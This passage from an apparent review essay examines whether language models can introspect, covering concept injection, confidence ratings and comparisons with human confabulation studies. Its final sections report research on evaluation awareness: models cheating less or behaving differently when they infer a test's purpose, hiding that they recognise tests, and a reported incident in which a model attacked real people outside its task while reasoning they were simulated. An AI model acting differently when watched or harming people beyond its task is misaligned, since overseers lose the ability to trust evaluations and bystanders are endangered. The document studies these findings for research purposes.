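The models might have learned only to recognise familiar or easy questions. To check, Park and colleagues first taught a model invented facts, then trained it on real trivia and asked which of the invented facts it knew. Its judgements about the invented facts also improved. Knowing which trivia is generally hard should help little with invented facts, so this result is better evidence of self-knowledge than the scores on real trivia. However, some invented facts may be easier to learn than others, and another model trained on the same facts might be able to identify those.

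### Deciding when to try again

A model's confidence can indicate how good its answer is even if the model doesn't act on it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and found that higher confidence generally went with better answers, but that the models didn't consistently reason for longer when they were unsure.

Researchers built a system to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 act on its confidence. Before doing any work on a problem, the model rates its chance of solving it. It then attempts the problem and rates its answer. A classifier trained on 100 other problems uses both ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or try again. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers and the doubts it expressed, but not its earlier working. If there are several attempts, a separate step chooses between them.

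Cao and colleagues call the first rating a feeling of knowing, although it doesn't follow a failed attempt at recall. They call the second a judgement of learning, but psychologists would call it confidence and reserve "judgement of learning" for predictions about a later test, as in *The Self-Reference Effect in Metamemory*. Readers who compare Cao's results with Huff and Ulakci's could easily conclude that models are both good and bad at judgements of learning, when the two teams measured different things.

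The system raised accuracy on 1,859 difficult problems from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four separate attempts every time and having a model choose among them gave 53.7% and cost almost twice as much. But the confidence ratings may not account for all of the system's gain, because it also shows the model its earlier doubts. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the full system got 47.0% right, and a version that retried at random got 45.7% with the same number of attempts. With so few problems, the difference could easily be due to chance.

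Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine models whose confidence ratings passed every test of sensitivity and calibration. Gemini 3 Flash was overconfident, but it tended to give higher ratings when it was right. Its ratings before an attempt had an AUROC of 0.818 and a calibration error of 0.465. A classifier that learned how Gemini used the scale reduced the error to 0.149.

With the extra attempts, accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where the model had little confidence in its first answer, but fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on high-confidence problems. The confidence ratings were little use for choosing between attempts at the same problem, because even after the model had written out a solution, its confidence depended much more on the problem than on the answer it had reached. Ratings typically varied by only 0.048 between attempts at the same problem, compared with 0.270 between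 problems.

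## Experiments that intervene inside the brain or the network

Researchers can test whether a self-report depends on an internal state by intervening inside the brain or the network, without changing anything the subject can see or read.

### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, receives little of the visual information that reaches the right. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one such patient, a teenager known as P.S., and described the results in *The Integrated Mind* (1978).

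P.S. looked at the middle of a screen while two pictures appeared too briefly for him to move his eyes. A chicken's claw on the right went to his left hemisphere, and a snowy scene on the left went to his right hemisphere. He then picked matching pictures from a set in full view. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When the researchers asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snowy scene had presumably prompted him to choose the shovel, but his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received that picture.

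This is an unusually clear case of confabulation. P.S.'s left hemisphere had the same information as a bystander who saw the claw and watched him point to a shovel with his left hand. His answer shows how readily a person can supply a reason without access to the real cause, but it doesn't show that people with intact brains also lack that access.

The best-known evidence also comes from only a handful of patients, and P.S.'s right hemisphere understood language unusually well. Years of epilepsy may have changed how these patients' brains were organised. In 2017 Yaïr Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could report whether and where an object had appeared anywhere in their field of vision, although they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded that the operation splits perception but not consciousness. Gazzaniga has replied that one hemisphere can pick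 up cues from the other, for instance from small movements. Neither view explains away what P.S. said about the shovel, but Pinto's results make it harder to treat the speaking hemisphere as completely cut off from the other.

### Movements that a surgeon caused

Some brain surgery requires the patient to be awake, which lets surgeons stimulate the brain with a weak current and ask what the patient notices. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made patients' hands move by stimulating the motor cortex, the patients told him that he had caused the movement and they had not.

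José Delgado's *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969) describes a patient who reacted differently. Stimulation made the man turn his head and body as if looking for something. It did so six times over two days, and each time he gave an ordinary reason, such as looking for his slippers or having heard a noise. But Delgado couldn't tell whether the man was making up a reason for the movement or had turned to investigate a noise that the current made him hear. In the second case his explanation would have been correct but incomplete, like that of Bortolotti's Sylvia, who really did think her stockings were the brightest.

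In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported the effects of electrically stimulating the brains of seven patients. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients an urge to move a limb or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although sensors on their muscles detected no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move, but they denied having moved.

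Researchers can use magnetic pulses from outside the skull to experiment on healthy people, but the results are less secure. In 1992 Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues asked people to move either index finger when they heard the click of the magnetic coil. People who responded quickly tended to move the finger opposite the stimulated side of the brain, and they didn't notice any influence. A team that included Mark Hallett, one of the original researchers, failed to reproduce the effect in 2003. If the pulses didn't affect people's choices, their reports of no influence were correct.

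### How concept injection works

Lindsey applied the same idea to language models with a technique called concept injection. To find the pattern for "bread", he gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for other words:

v = a(bread) − average a(other words)

To inject the concept, he added this pattern to the model's activations at one layer while it processed a different text:

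h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original set of activations and α is the strength of the injection. Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose one had only three, with values of (3, 1, 5) for "bread" and (1, 1, 2) on average. The pattern would be the difference, (2, 0, 3), and injecting it at strength 2 would add (4, 0, 6) to h.

The prompt explained that a researcher could inject thoughts into the model, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection started just before this question and continued throughout the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed a thought, named the right concept, and gave a coherent answer. The model also had to report the thought before using the word for the concept, because a model that has already written "bread" can work out what happened by reading its own reply. In one case Claude Opus 4.1 denied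 detecting anything, mentioned "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then changed its answer.

Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Models usually failed to notice weak injections, while very strong ones dominated the reply. After one injection of "dust", for example, the model described a faint speck of dust instead of a thought about dust.

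Lindsey tested whether an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. Injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was no didn't make it say yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether the model was claiming to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the injected word. When the prompt let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

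The explanation in the prompt mattered more. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it was aware of the injected concept. The model compared one injected thought to "a gentle intrusion or a whisper", but such descriptions deserve little weight because the experiment can confirm only that it detected a thought and named it.

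### Results on other models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject concepts into Claude, so they have used models whose activations anyone can access. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest with 821 concepts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that can also process images. The table shows results for both large models and for two of the six.

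| Model | Reported a thought | Reported and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, Lederman and Mahowald | 3.6–53.9%, depending on layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald | 4.3–31.7%, depending on layer | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 61.3% | 4.7% | 0 of 151 |

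The two teams used different prompts and scoring rules, and Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent replies, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. They do show that the basic effect isn't limited to Claude, and that a model can often report an injection while rarely naming the concept.

A general bias toward saying yes explains some models' answers better than it explains Claude's. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. Injections made it more likely to say yes, and equally so whether the question was about injected thoughts or about whether humans can breathe underwater. Lederman and Mahowald found no strong general bias in Qwen3-235B, but at one setting it said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.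 At many layers it also said that another model had received an injection as often as it said so of itself. The question about its own thoughts got clearly more yes answers than all the others only at some layers and strengths.

In December 2026 Derek Shiller repeated a year of these experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" in *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. He adds that outsiders can't test the most plausible candidates for introspection, so it is up to the companies that own these models to show that they differ from open ones.

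### Detecting a change without identifying it

When Qwen3-235B reported a thought but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model that could partly identify the injected concept would make wrong guesses related to it. They propose that models detect only that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

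Three further experiments support this. In the first, the researchers inserted the concept word, such as "Bread", into the conversation before the question, as if the model had said it. This improved naming much more than detection. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began to reply. Qwen still detected injections at about the same rate, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. In the third, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while right ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. This suggests that the continuing injection eventually pushes the model into using the right word.

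Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a person invents an explanation to fit a real event. The comparison fits the guess but not the detection, because the shoppers who chose stockings never noticed an odd influence and denied it when the interviewer suggested one. Penfield's patients are a closer match, since they could tell that a movement wasn't their own.

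There is also some evidence that naming the concept depends on more than the injection itself. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B the same injections but asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. The model gave the injected word 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% (counting only exact matches) when they asked about thoughts. If the injection alone were enough, both questions should have produced the word about equally often. But none of the other models that followed the instructions showed this advantage.

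### The circuit behind the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how an injection leads to a report, mainly in Gemma-3-27B. Lindsey advised the project, so it isn't independent of his own work. They found features, or recurring patterns of activity, that they call gates, which push the model towards its default answer of no. Injecting a concept activates many other features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, that turn the gates down. Once the gates are weak enough, the model can answer yes.

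To test this account, they reset the most important gates to their normal values during injections, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model falsely reported injected thoughts up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore help cause the report. Resetting them had less effect on the model's ability to name the concept when the researchers made it begin its reply by saying it had detected one. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's evidence that detecting a change and identifying it are largely separate.

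The ability to tell injections from ordinary runs appears late in training. Before assistant training, about 40% of Gemma's answers reported an injected thought, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to nearly zero only when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, after first training it to imitate good ones.

But assistant training can also stop a model from reporting what it detects. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse requests, so they removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse. Detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between detection and reporting in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model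 denied that anyone had injected a concept into an earlier part of the conversation, but its middle layers showed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt accurately explained how introspection might work in AI, the model's reports of injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

This resembles covert detection in choice blindness, where people's pupils widened at swaps they didn't mention. In both cases, counting only what the subject says underestimates what the brain or network has registered. But a signal in the middle layers, like a wider pupil, doesn't prove that the subject could have reported it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected patterns associated with pain into a model. The patterns changed the model's behaviour and were still detectable at the point where it formed its answer. The model could learn to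 name them perfectly, but without that training it almost never reported them more often than in matched control conditions. The one exception was a difference of 2.2 percentage points.

### Finding the altered word or sentence

Asking a model where a change occurred avoids the bias towards yes. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three models ten marked words, altered the activations for one word or none, and asked which word was affected. The models identified the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers found two groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. One group influenced whether the model reported a change, and the other influenced which word it named. When they redirected the second group's attention to a different word, that word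 usually became the most common answer.

However, locating a change may not be very demanding. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and trained a simple classifier to find it from activations at the end of the prompt. The classifier was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the model. The model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers later. Early in the model's training, the classifier already scored 98.3% while the model still performed at chance. Strong changes left detectable traces in networks with random, untrained parameters. The change evidently spreads through a network by itself, and a model only has to learn to use a signal that is easy to find.

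### When the prompt does the pushing

An injection makes a model's activations unusual, so a model that can detect only that its activations are unusual will appear to detect injections. Singh and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding a condition in which they did not edit the activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

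Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought when the text had been manipulated instead, but the only other answer available was that nothing unusual had happened. The test may have been unfair to the models, because neither answer was quite right. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. With three answers, Llama performed close to chance and too often answered that its activations had been altered. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers, also failed with three.

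Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that images cause similar confusion. When they changed the prompt slightly, Gemma-3-27B claimed to detect an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures. It reported "temptation" for a picture of an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. The original prompt produced hardly any false alarms, but showing the model an unrelated object during an injection cut its success rate from 34.7% to 2.7%. Stronger injections made it more likely to report the concept as something it could see. These models were bad at what psychologists call reality monitoring, which is telling what one perceives from what one thinks.

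These results are strong evidence that models don't reliably know where an unusual state came from, but weaker evidence that they can't introspect. Someone might notice a sudden craving for chocolate without knowing whether an advertisement caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could likewise monitor its own states without knowing their source. Zou and colleagues go further and argue that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it.

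### Neurofeedback

Related experiments test whether models can control their internal states. In one form of human neurofeedback, people try to make a circle on a screen grow, without knowing that its size depends on a pattern in their brain activity. Some learn to produce the pattern by trial and error.

Li Ji-An and colleagues adapted this to language models in 2025. They labelled sentences according to the model's own activations, showed it some examples, and asked it to predict the labels of new sentences. In one version the labels largely followed whether a sentence described something morally wrong, such as a mother telling her crying baby that she hated her, so a model could predict them by reading the sentences. Singh and colleagues created new labels that still came from the activations but no longer matched the sentences' meaning, and accuracy fell almost to what a model would get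 by always giving the more common label. This removes the reason for thinking that the original result required access to internal states. Models may still have access to some internal states, because an arbitrary pattern may be especially hard to read.

The same problem affects tests of control. Ji-An's team also asked models to produce sentences that matched a label, and a model can do that by writing about something kind or cruel. *In-Context Neurofeedback*, published in September 2026, describes a stricter test. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and received a score after each repetition. The score depended on its activations, for example on how positive they were, but the prompt didn't explain this. If the model could control its activations, they should have shifted in whichever direction raised the score.

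In the main example, activations became more positive in both cases and also when the scores were random. Across four models and three kinds of target, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. The models may have been unable to control their activations, or they may never have worked out what the score rewarded. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), published in October, did detect some control but did not address whether it amounted to introspection.

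Models are better at changing their own internal activity when the prompt names the target. Lindsey told models either to think or not to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence. The pattern for "aquariums" was stronger than normal in both cases, and stronger when he told them to think about it. Anthropic has since reported that, when a user asks, Claude can also adjust the patterns it readily puts into words. The instructions do change the network's activity, but a model could produce that change by responding to them in the usual way, without monitoring the result.

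### Teaching a model to read its own activations

Several teams have trained models to describe themselves, and the models' reports often became more accurate. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, show why accuracy isn't enough. They trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as the activation of a single neuron at a particular word. If the neuron is usually active after greetings, a model could learn to report a high value whenever it reads "hello", without using the neuron at all. The researchers call this causal bypass.

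To check for it, they replaced the neuron's value with a random one and tested whether the report matched the new value. After ordinary training, reports were accurate for natural values but often wrong for replacement values. For neurons in late layers, and at words far from the question, they were no better than chance. Reports were most accurate for neurons in early layers at words close to the question, where their correlation with the replacement values reached 0.86.

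Tang and colleagues then included replaced values in the training, so that a model could no longer do well by reading the text alone. Its reports followed the replaced values much more closely and stayed more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the ability didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of the training, so the model had learned to read particular quantities rather than to inspect itself in general.

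The same check could show whether the models that Plunkett's team trained based their reports on the preferences guiding their choices or on a stored description. If researchers changed the activations that represent one preference weight while a model was choosing, a report based on those activations should change too.

### Second-order representation

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in the strong sense. One is privileged access, which concept injection meets by design because nothing in the text reveals the injection. The other is second-order representation, which means the system must have an internal state that represents something about another of its states, such as "my answer was a guess".

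They use sentiment analysis to explain the difference. A model uses its activations to classify a film review as positive, but nobody thinks it is reporting on those activations. It represents the review, not its own processing. Similarly, an ordinary computer program uses the values in its memory, while some programs can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A model would have to do something similar with its own activations to meet the second condition.

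Lindsey looked for indirect evidence for this by asking the model whether it noticed an unexpected thought. Injecting "love" might push a model to complete "I am thinking about" with "love", but it doesn't obviously push the model to say yes to this question. Lindsey therefore argues that the model must register something about its own state before answering yes. Singh and colleagues object that a simple threshold could produce the same answer. The circuit that Macar's team found doesn't settle the disagreement, because gates that weaken when activity is unusual may work much like a threshold.

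The human cases have the same difficulty. P.S. fails the test of privileged access, because the hemisphere that explained the choice of the shovel had no more information about its cause than a bystander. Desmurget's patients did better, because they reported an urge to move while their muscles were still and an observer had nothing to see. But the report of an urge may be a direct translation of the state the current produced, just as a model may say "love" after an injection of "love". When Penfield's patients said that a movement wasn't theirs, they may have been judging their own intentions, or their brains may have registered a movement that no motor plan had predicted.

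A human version of Singh's test would ask patients to distinguish an urge caused by stimulation from one caused by suggestion. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish second-order representation, since the two kinds of urge might simply feel different. Singh and colleagues say the same of their own test. To study human confidence, psychologists compare mathematical models in which people reuse the evidence behind a decision with models in which they assess the decision separately. Research on animals needed brain recordings as well as behavioural evidence to make progress. Singh and colleagues think researchers can realistically get similar evidence for language models, because they can observe everything a network computes.

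## Whether human self-knowledge is a fair baseline

Writers often use psychological findings about people to judge language models' self-reports. Some argue that people confabulate too, so nobody should hold a model to a higher standard. Others argue that people have real self-knowledge, so the self-reports of a model without it deserve no trust. Both groups assume that human self-knowledge has a single level, which a model either reaches or doesn't.

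### Two readings of the human record

The first argument relies on experiments like the stockings and the card trick, in which people didn't know what had influenced them, or even which option they had picked. *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a modest version of this argument, that people can correctly report that they wanted something and still make up the reason. The human experiments support that much. But concluding that people are no better than models requires ignoring two other results. Morris's participants gave reports of what they cared about in a home that closely matched their choices, and Grassi's participants later picked out most of the swapped colour photographs they had let pass. Even if people and models were equally bad at explaining themselves, that would be a reason to check the explanations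 of both.

The second argument relies on results like Morris's but omits how much his task helped people by naming every attribute. It also omits evidence that people often lack self-knowledge. Students who named the detergent Tide after memorising "ocean-moon" almost never mentioned the words when explaining their choice, and the number of people who knew each answer predicted students' memories better than the students' own feelings of knowing did. The argument similarly omits evidence of self-knowledge in models. GPT-4o could partly report preferences it had picked up from examples, and Llama predicted its own next words better than GPT-4o predicted them.

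Whether a model's self-knowledge seems good or poor can therefore depend on which human experiment it is compared with. The large Qwen model named a hint in 38% of the cases where the hint mattered, which seems good compared with the shoppers but poor compared with the people choosing homes.

Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers scrutinise the machine's score but hardly ever ask how the human equivalent was chosen and scored. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of grammar, where critics may expect a network to be almost perfect while excusing people's mistakes as slips. Someone who says that people confabulate too makes the reverse mistake of measuring the model against people at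 their worst.

### What a fair comparison requires

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a given test. It uses an example from developmental psychology, a field that has long had to compare very different minds. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they evidently know something that their clumsy hands don't show. Removing a limit on performance doesn't always reveal more competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language instead. He learned some words but never the grammar, which made it more likely that the difference in linguistic competence between chimpanzees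 and humans was real.

Firestone draws three methods from research on image recognition.

- *Limit the machine as nature limits people.* Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a network call it a dog, though people notice nothing. When researchers made the networks look through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them looked doglike to people as well.
- *Limit people as designers limit the machine.* Networks labelled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". They had to choose from a fixed list, and people given labels from the same list tended to agree with them more often than chance would predict.
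- *Fit the task to the subject.* People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but only because the experimenters had used patches selected for people. With patches selected for networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

Because of the third method, a fair test doesn't have to be identical for humans and language models. Psychologists who study how rats and adults respond to rewards can give the rats food and the adults money.

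Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the same distinction to language models. They describe a study in which people beat models at judging verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Experiments on self-knowledge have the same weakness. Morris told his participants to attend to how they were choosing. Lindsey's model rarely mentioned an injected concept until the prompt explained that someone might inject one, and a Qwen model reported far more injections when the prompt accurately explained how introspection might work. The imbalance can also favour the model. Karvonen's team trained its models on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour,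 which is far more practice than the shoppers in the human studies had.

Even identical instructions can be harder for one subject to follow than another. Language models did badly at letter puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this as a failure of analogy, but others replied that the new puzzles required counting along the alphabet. People can do this by glancing back at it, but the models of the time did it poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly mentions that, in a test of whether models understand false beliefs, a model without assistant training may fail to answer in the required format but still assign the right completion a higher probability.

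This defence is weaker when researchers are testing self-knowledge. Hu and Frank found that models often do better at grammar when researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences than when they ask it which sentence is better English. Millière and Rathkopf reasonably treat the question as an extra demand, because a system can know grammar without being able to discuss it. But to test whether a model can report what it knows, researchers have to ask it and check its answer against the probabilities.

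Even when instructions and information are matched, the scores have to mean the same thing. Suppose two people report their preferences in perfect proportion to the true weights, but one uses numbers up to 10 and the other uses numbers up to 100. If their correlations are calculated separately, as Morris did, both are 1. If their answers are pooled into one calculation, as in Plunkett's study, the correlation is lower. Skill at the underlying task matters too. In the research on ageing, a difference in memory looked like a difference in self-knowledge. A fair comparison therefore needs the same task or an equally demanding one, the same information, the same scoring and subjects of comparable skill. The case for the first two conditions comes from Firestone and from Millière and Rathkopf, and the case for the other two comes from the measurement problems in the experiments.

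### Which experiments have a human match

Few of the designs meet these conditions.

| Design | People | Models | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cause | Stockings, word pairs | Hints in a prompt | Poor: different tasks, and the model can reread the hint |
| Swapped answer | Wu's annotators | Wu's fifteen models | Partial: similar material, but the models still had their first reply |
| Weights behind a choice | Morris's homes and films | Plunkett's characters | Partial: similar task, different outsiders and scoring |
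| Predicting one's own answers | None in Binder's study | Llama and GPT-4o | None |
| Feeling of knowing | Hart, Nelson | Park, Moran and Whiting | Poor: people judged only the answers they had missed |
| Confidence | Cash's participants | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Good: same tasks and scoring, but old models |
| Judgement of learning | Huff and Ulakci's participants | ChatGPT | Partial: same sentences, but a model doesn't forget overnight |
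| Change inside the brain or network | Stimulation patients | Concept injection | Poor: no shared task |

The most closely matched comparison of people and chatbots, by Cash's team, produced the least dramatic result. It found little overall difference in calibration between the two. Even in that study, their skill wasn't always comparable, because Gemini could hardly play the drawing game.

The parallel between shoppers and models that leave a hint out of their explanations is much more striking, but it can't be used to compare their rates. A better comparison would be easy to make. Researchers could give students and models the same multiple-choice questions, add the line about what a Stanford professor thinks to half of them, and ask everyone to explain their answers. Since each student can answer a question only once, the researchers would have to estimate the hint's effect from group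 averages. They should score the models the same way, even though they could measure the effect on a model more precisely.

### Reasons borrowed from people

A matched experiment could still mislead, because language models learn from text that people wrote. The reason Qwen3-8B gave for choosing *Phineas and Ferb* was that the show had been a big hit, and a person might well have given the same reason. This similarity is weak evidence that people and models confabulate in the same way, since the model could have learned the excuse from text without sharing whatever leads people to make it.

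If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people also explain their own behavior with common theories about what influences people. Those theories are sometimes right about people, as they were about the job applicant's credentials. A model that applies them to itself will be right only where it responds to the same influences as a person. For example, it can say that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, as a child would, when it used a different method. So a model could explain itself less accurately than people do even if neither introspected, and comparing it with the human baseline would make that gap look like a difference in introspection.

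To reduce the problem, researchers can test causes that no human theory would suggest. Good examples are the parameter names "max" and "min" that misled Gemma and the random weights that made Jason Bourne prefer a vacuum cleaner with poor filtration.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, another LessWrong essay, argues more broadly from how models are trained. A model first learns to predict text by other authors, and understanding people helps with that far more than understanding itself. Later training rewards helpful answers and correct solutions, which a model can mostly produce without monitoring its own states. Even if some introspective ability developed, it might cover only one kind of state, and the model might not use it when writing "I", because that word referred to someone else in most of its training text. The essay gives the example of a person continuing a Reddit thread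 in which a stranger starts to describe his visual imagery. That person's own imagery would help little, except insofar as both people are human.

*How I stopped being sure* answers the claim that training gives models no reason to develop self-knowledge. Anthropic has trained Claude to recognise and move away from words that someone else inserted into its responses, and a model could do this by comparing them with what it had been about to write. Lindsey's "bread" experiment suggests that models sometimes do, but this is evidence of only a narrow ability. Tang's models learned to report some neurons and not others, which supports the warning about generalising.

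The essay's other evidence is weaker. In one case, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were talking to each other, and one wrote that it could feel "diminishing returns approaching" and wanted to change the subject, and then did so. The essay suggests that training on long programming tasks may have taught the model to change tactics when it stops making progress. The model's statement fits what it did, but anyone reading the conversation could have seen that it had gone stale. Showing that the model knew something a reader couldn't would require a case where the text still looked fresh and the model correctly predicted that it was about to change course.

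### Rereading and shared mistakes

A model can reread what it said, while people in the card trick had only their memories. Researchers could give people a written record of each choice, in the spirit of Firestone's second method, and people would presumably catch nearly every swap. Researchers could also take the record away from the model by prefilling the wrong answer. Either would be fairer than comparing the 13% of swaps that people reported at once with the near-perfect scores of Wu's better models. The record is much less help when a model has to give reasons for its answer, because it contains the answer and any working the model wrote out, but not necessarily the cause of either.

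Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If three people each independently overlook an error 20% of the time, all three will overlook it less than 1% of the time. If three copies of a model always overlook the same errors, the figure stays at 20%. So an experiment in which ninety people predict the Oscars can provide evidence about people in general, at least roughly, but one with ten runs of ChatGPT provides evidence only about ChatGPT.

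People tend to make the same mistakes about reasons, though. The readers and observers in the job-applicant experiment shared most of their errors, and no shopper mentioned position. People vary a good deal in what they remember and prefer, but much less in their theories of why people do things, so asking a second person about reasons may add less than it seems to.

### Suspecting a test

Psychologists have worried for decades that people guess what an experiment is about and behave accordingly. Language models now do something similar, and their behavior seems to depend more on what they think a test is for than on whether they suspect they are being tested.

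*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

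*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task built to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results fit Hsu and Arnesen's, despite an apparent conflict, because the added line revealed what the test was measuring as well as that it was a test. They come from a single task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference, and peralice calls them tentative.

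Anthropic's figures leave it unclear how much evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

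A model may also recognise a test and not mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. If both figures describe similar conversations, this resembles the covert detection that Grassi found in people who noticed swapped photographs but never objected. Most of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

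That explanation is also a self-report, and a case from July 2026 is a reason to be careful with it. During a security test by the British government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. "I thought it was only a test" can therefore be a rationalisation. There is good evidence that Grassi's silent participants noticed the swaps, but not that they stayed silent for the reason they gave.

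Nearly all of this evidence concerns how models behave, and it doesn't show how much their self-descriptions change when they suspect a test. Since people have suspicions too, the fairest remedy is to tell some people and some models one purpose for the study, tell the others a different one, and see whether the self-reports differ.

### Better than people, or incapable?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether people are the right standard. In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that language models may introspect better than people do. They reject five objections, and the experiments give their view considerable support.

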